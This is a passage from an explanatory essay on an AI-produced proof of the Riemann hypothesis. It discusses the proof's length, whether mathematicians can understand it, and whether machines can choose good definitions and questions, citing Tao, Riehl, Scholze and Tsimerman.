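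The unpublished prose version is also shorter than Alpöge first said. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The true length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of them are unnecessary. That lowers Jay's estimate for the compact edition from just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics to about 310. The estimate is rough, because compact code probably contains more per line. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge plans to write a proper version once he can simplify the argument.

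Claude itself may yet explain the proof. Litt told Science Friday that he would expect an AI that could prove a great theorem to be able to explain it too. Riehl said that an AI that produces a large, obscure proof hasn't finished its job.

Tao proposes a stricter rule, that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if no person could explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Alpöge hadn't mastered large parts of the argument when he released it, so it probably failed this test at the time.

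It would pass if he or another number theorist could present the whole argument and answer experts' questions. A readable proof of the thirteen statements that Rubinstein's guide leaves unproved would be a big step towards that. If people used chains of theta lifts to prove something new, perhaps about functions that Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover, that would be even better evidence of understanding. If none of this has happened in fifty years, the Riemann hypothesis will be like the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accept even though nobody can explain briefly why it is true.

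### Who chooses the questions?

Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which definitions to use. For example, they define primes to exclude 1. If 1 were prime, you could write 6 as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and every whole number above 1 would no longer be a product of primes in only one way. In a passage that Bessis quotes, Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, says he cares most about definitions. He adds that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, because you first have to find problems that need them.

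Questions vary in quality too. Nobody knows whether the 10^50th decimal digit of π is odd, but the answer would probably teach us nothing else. A machine that could settle any question but couldn't tell good ones from bad ones would need people to choose its questions. It could be better than people at proving theorems without being better at a mathematician's whole job.

In March 2026 Riehl told Science Friday that she had seen no examples of AI posing problems or opening up new areas of mathematics. In July the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

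Choosing interesting conjectures is harder than producing them. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that generated conjectures about networks. Mathematicians published proofs of some of them, but they had to pick out the interesting ones themselves.

The evidence from 2026 is thin. The best example of a machine-made definition is a distance between tensors that OpenAI's model needed for a particular proof about matrix multiplication. As for questions, Anthropic calls Claude's August result about the zeros of the zeta function an unintended by-product of Sumner's request for a full proof. Claude found a related question that it could answer, which is a useful skill, but mathematicians had already been working on that question for decades.

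A fairer test would be to publish new questions and definitions from machines and mathematicians together, without saying which came from whom, and see after ten years which ones other people had used.
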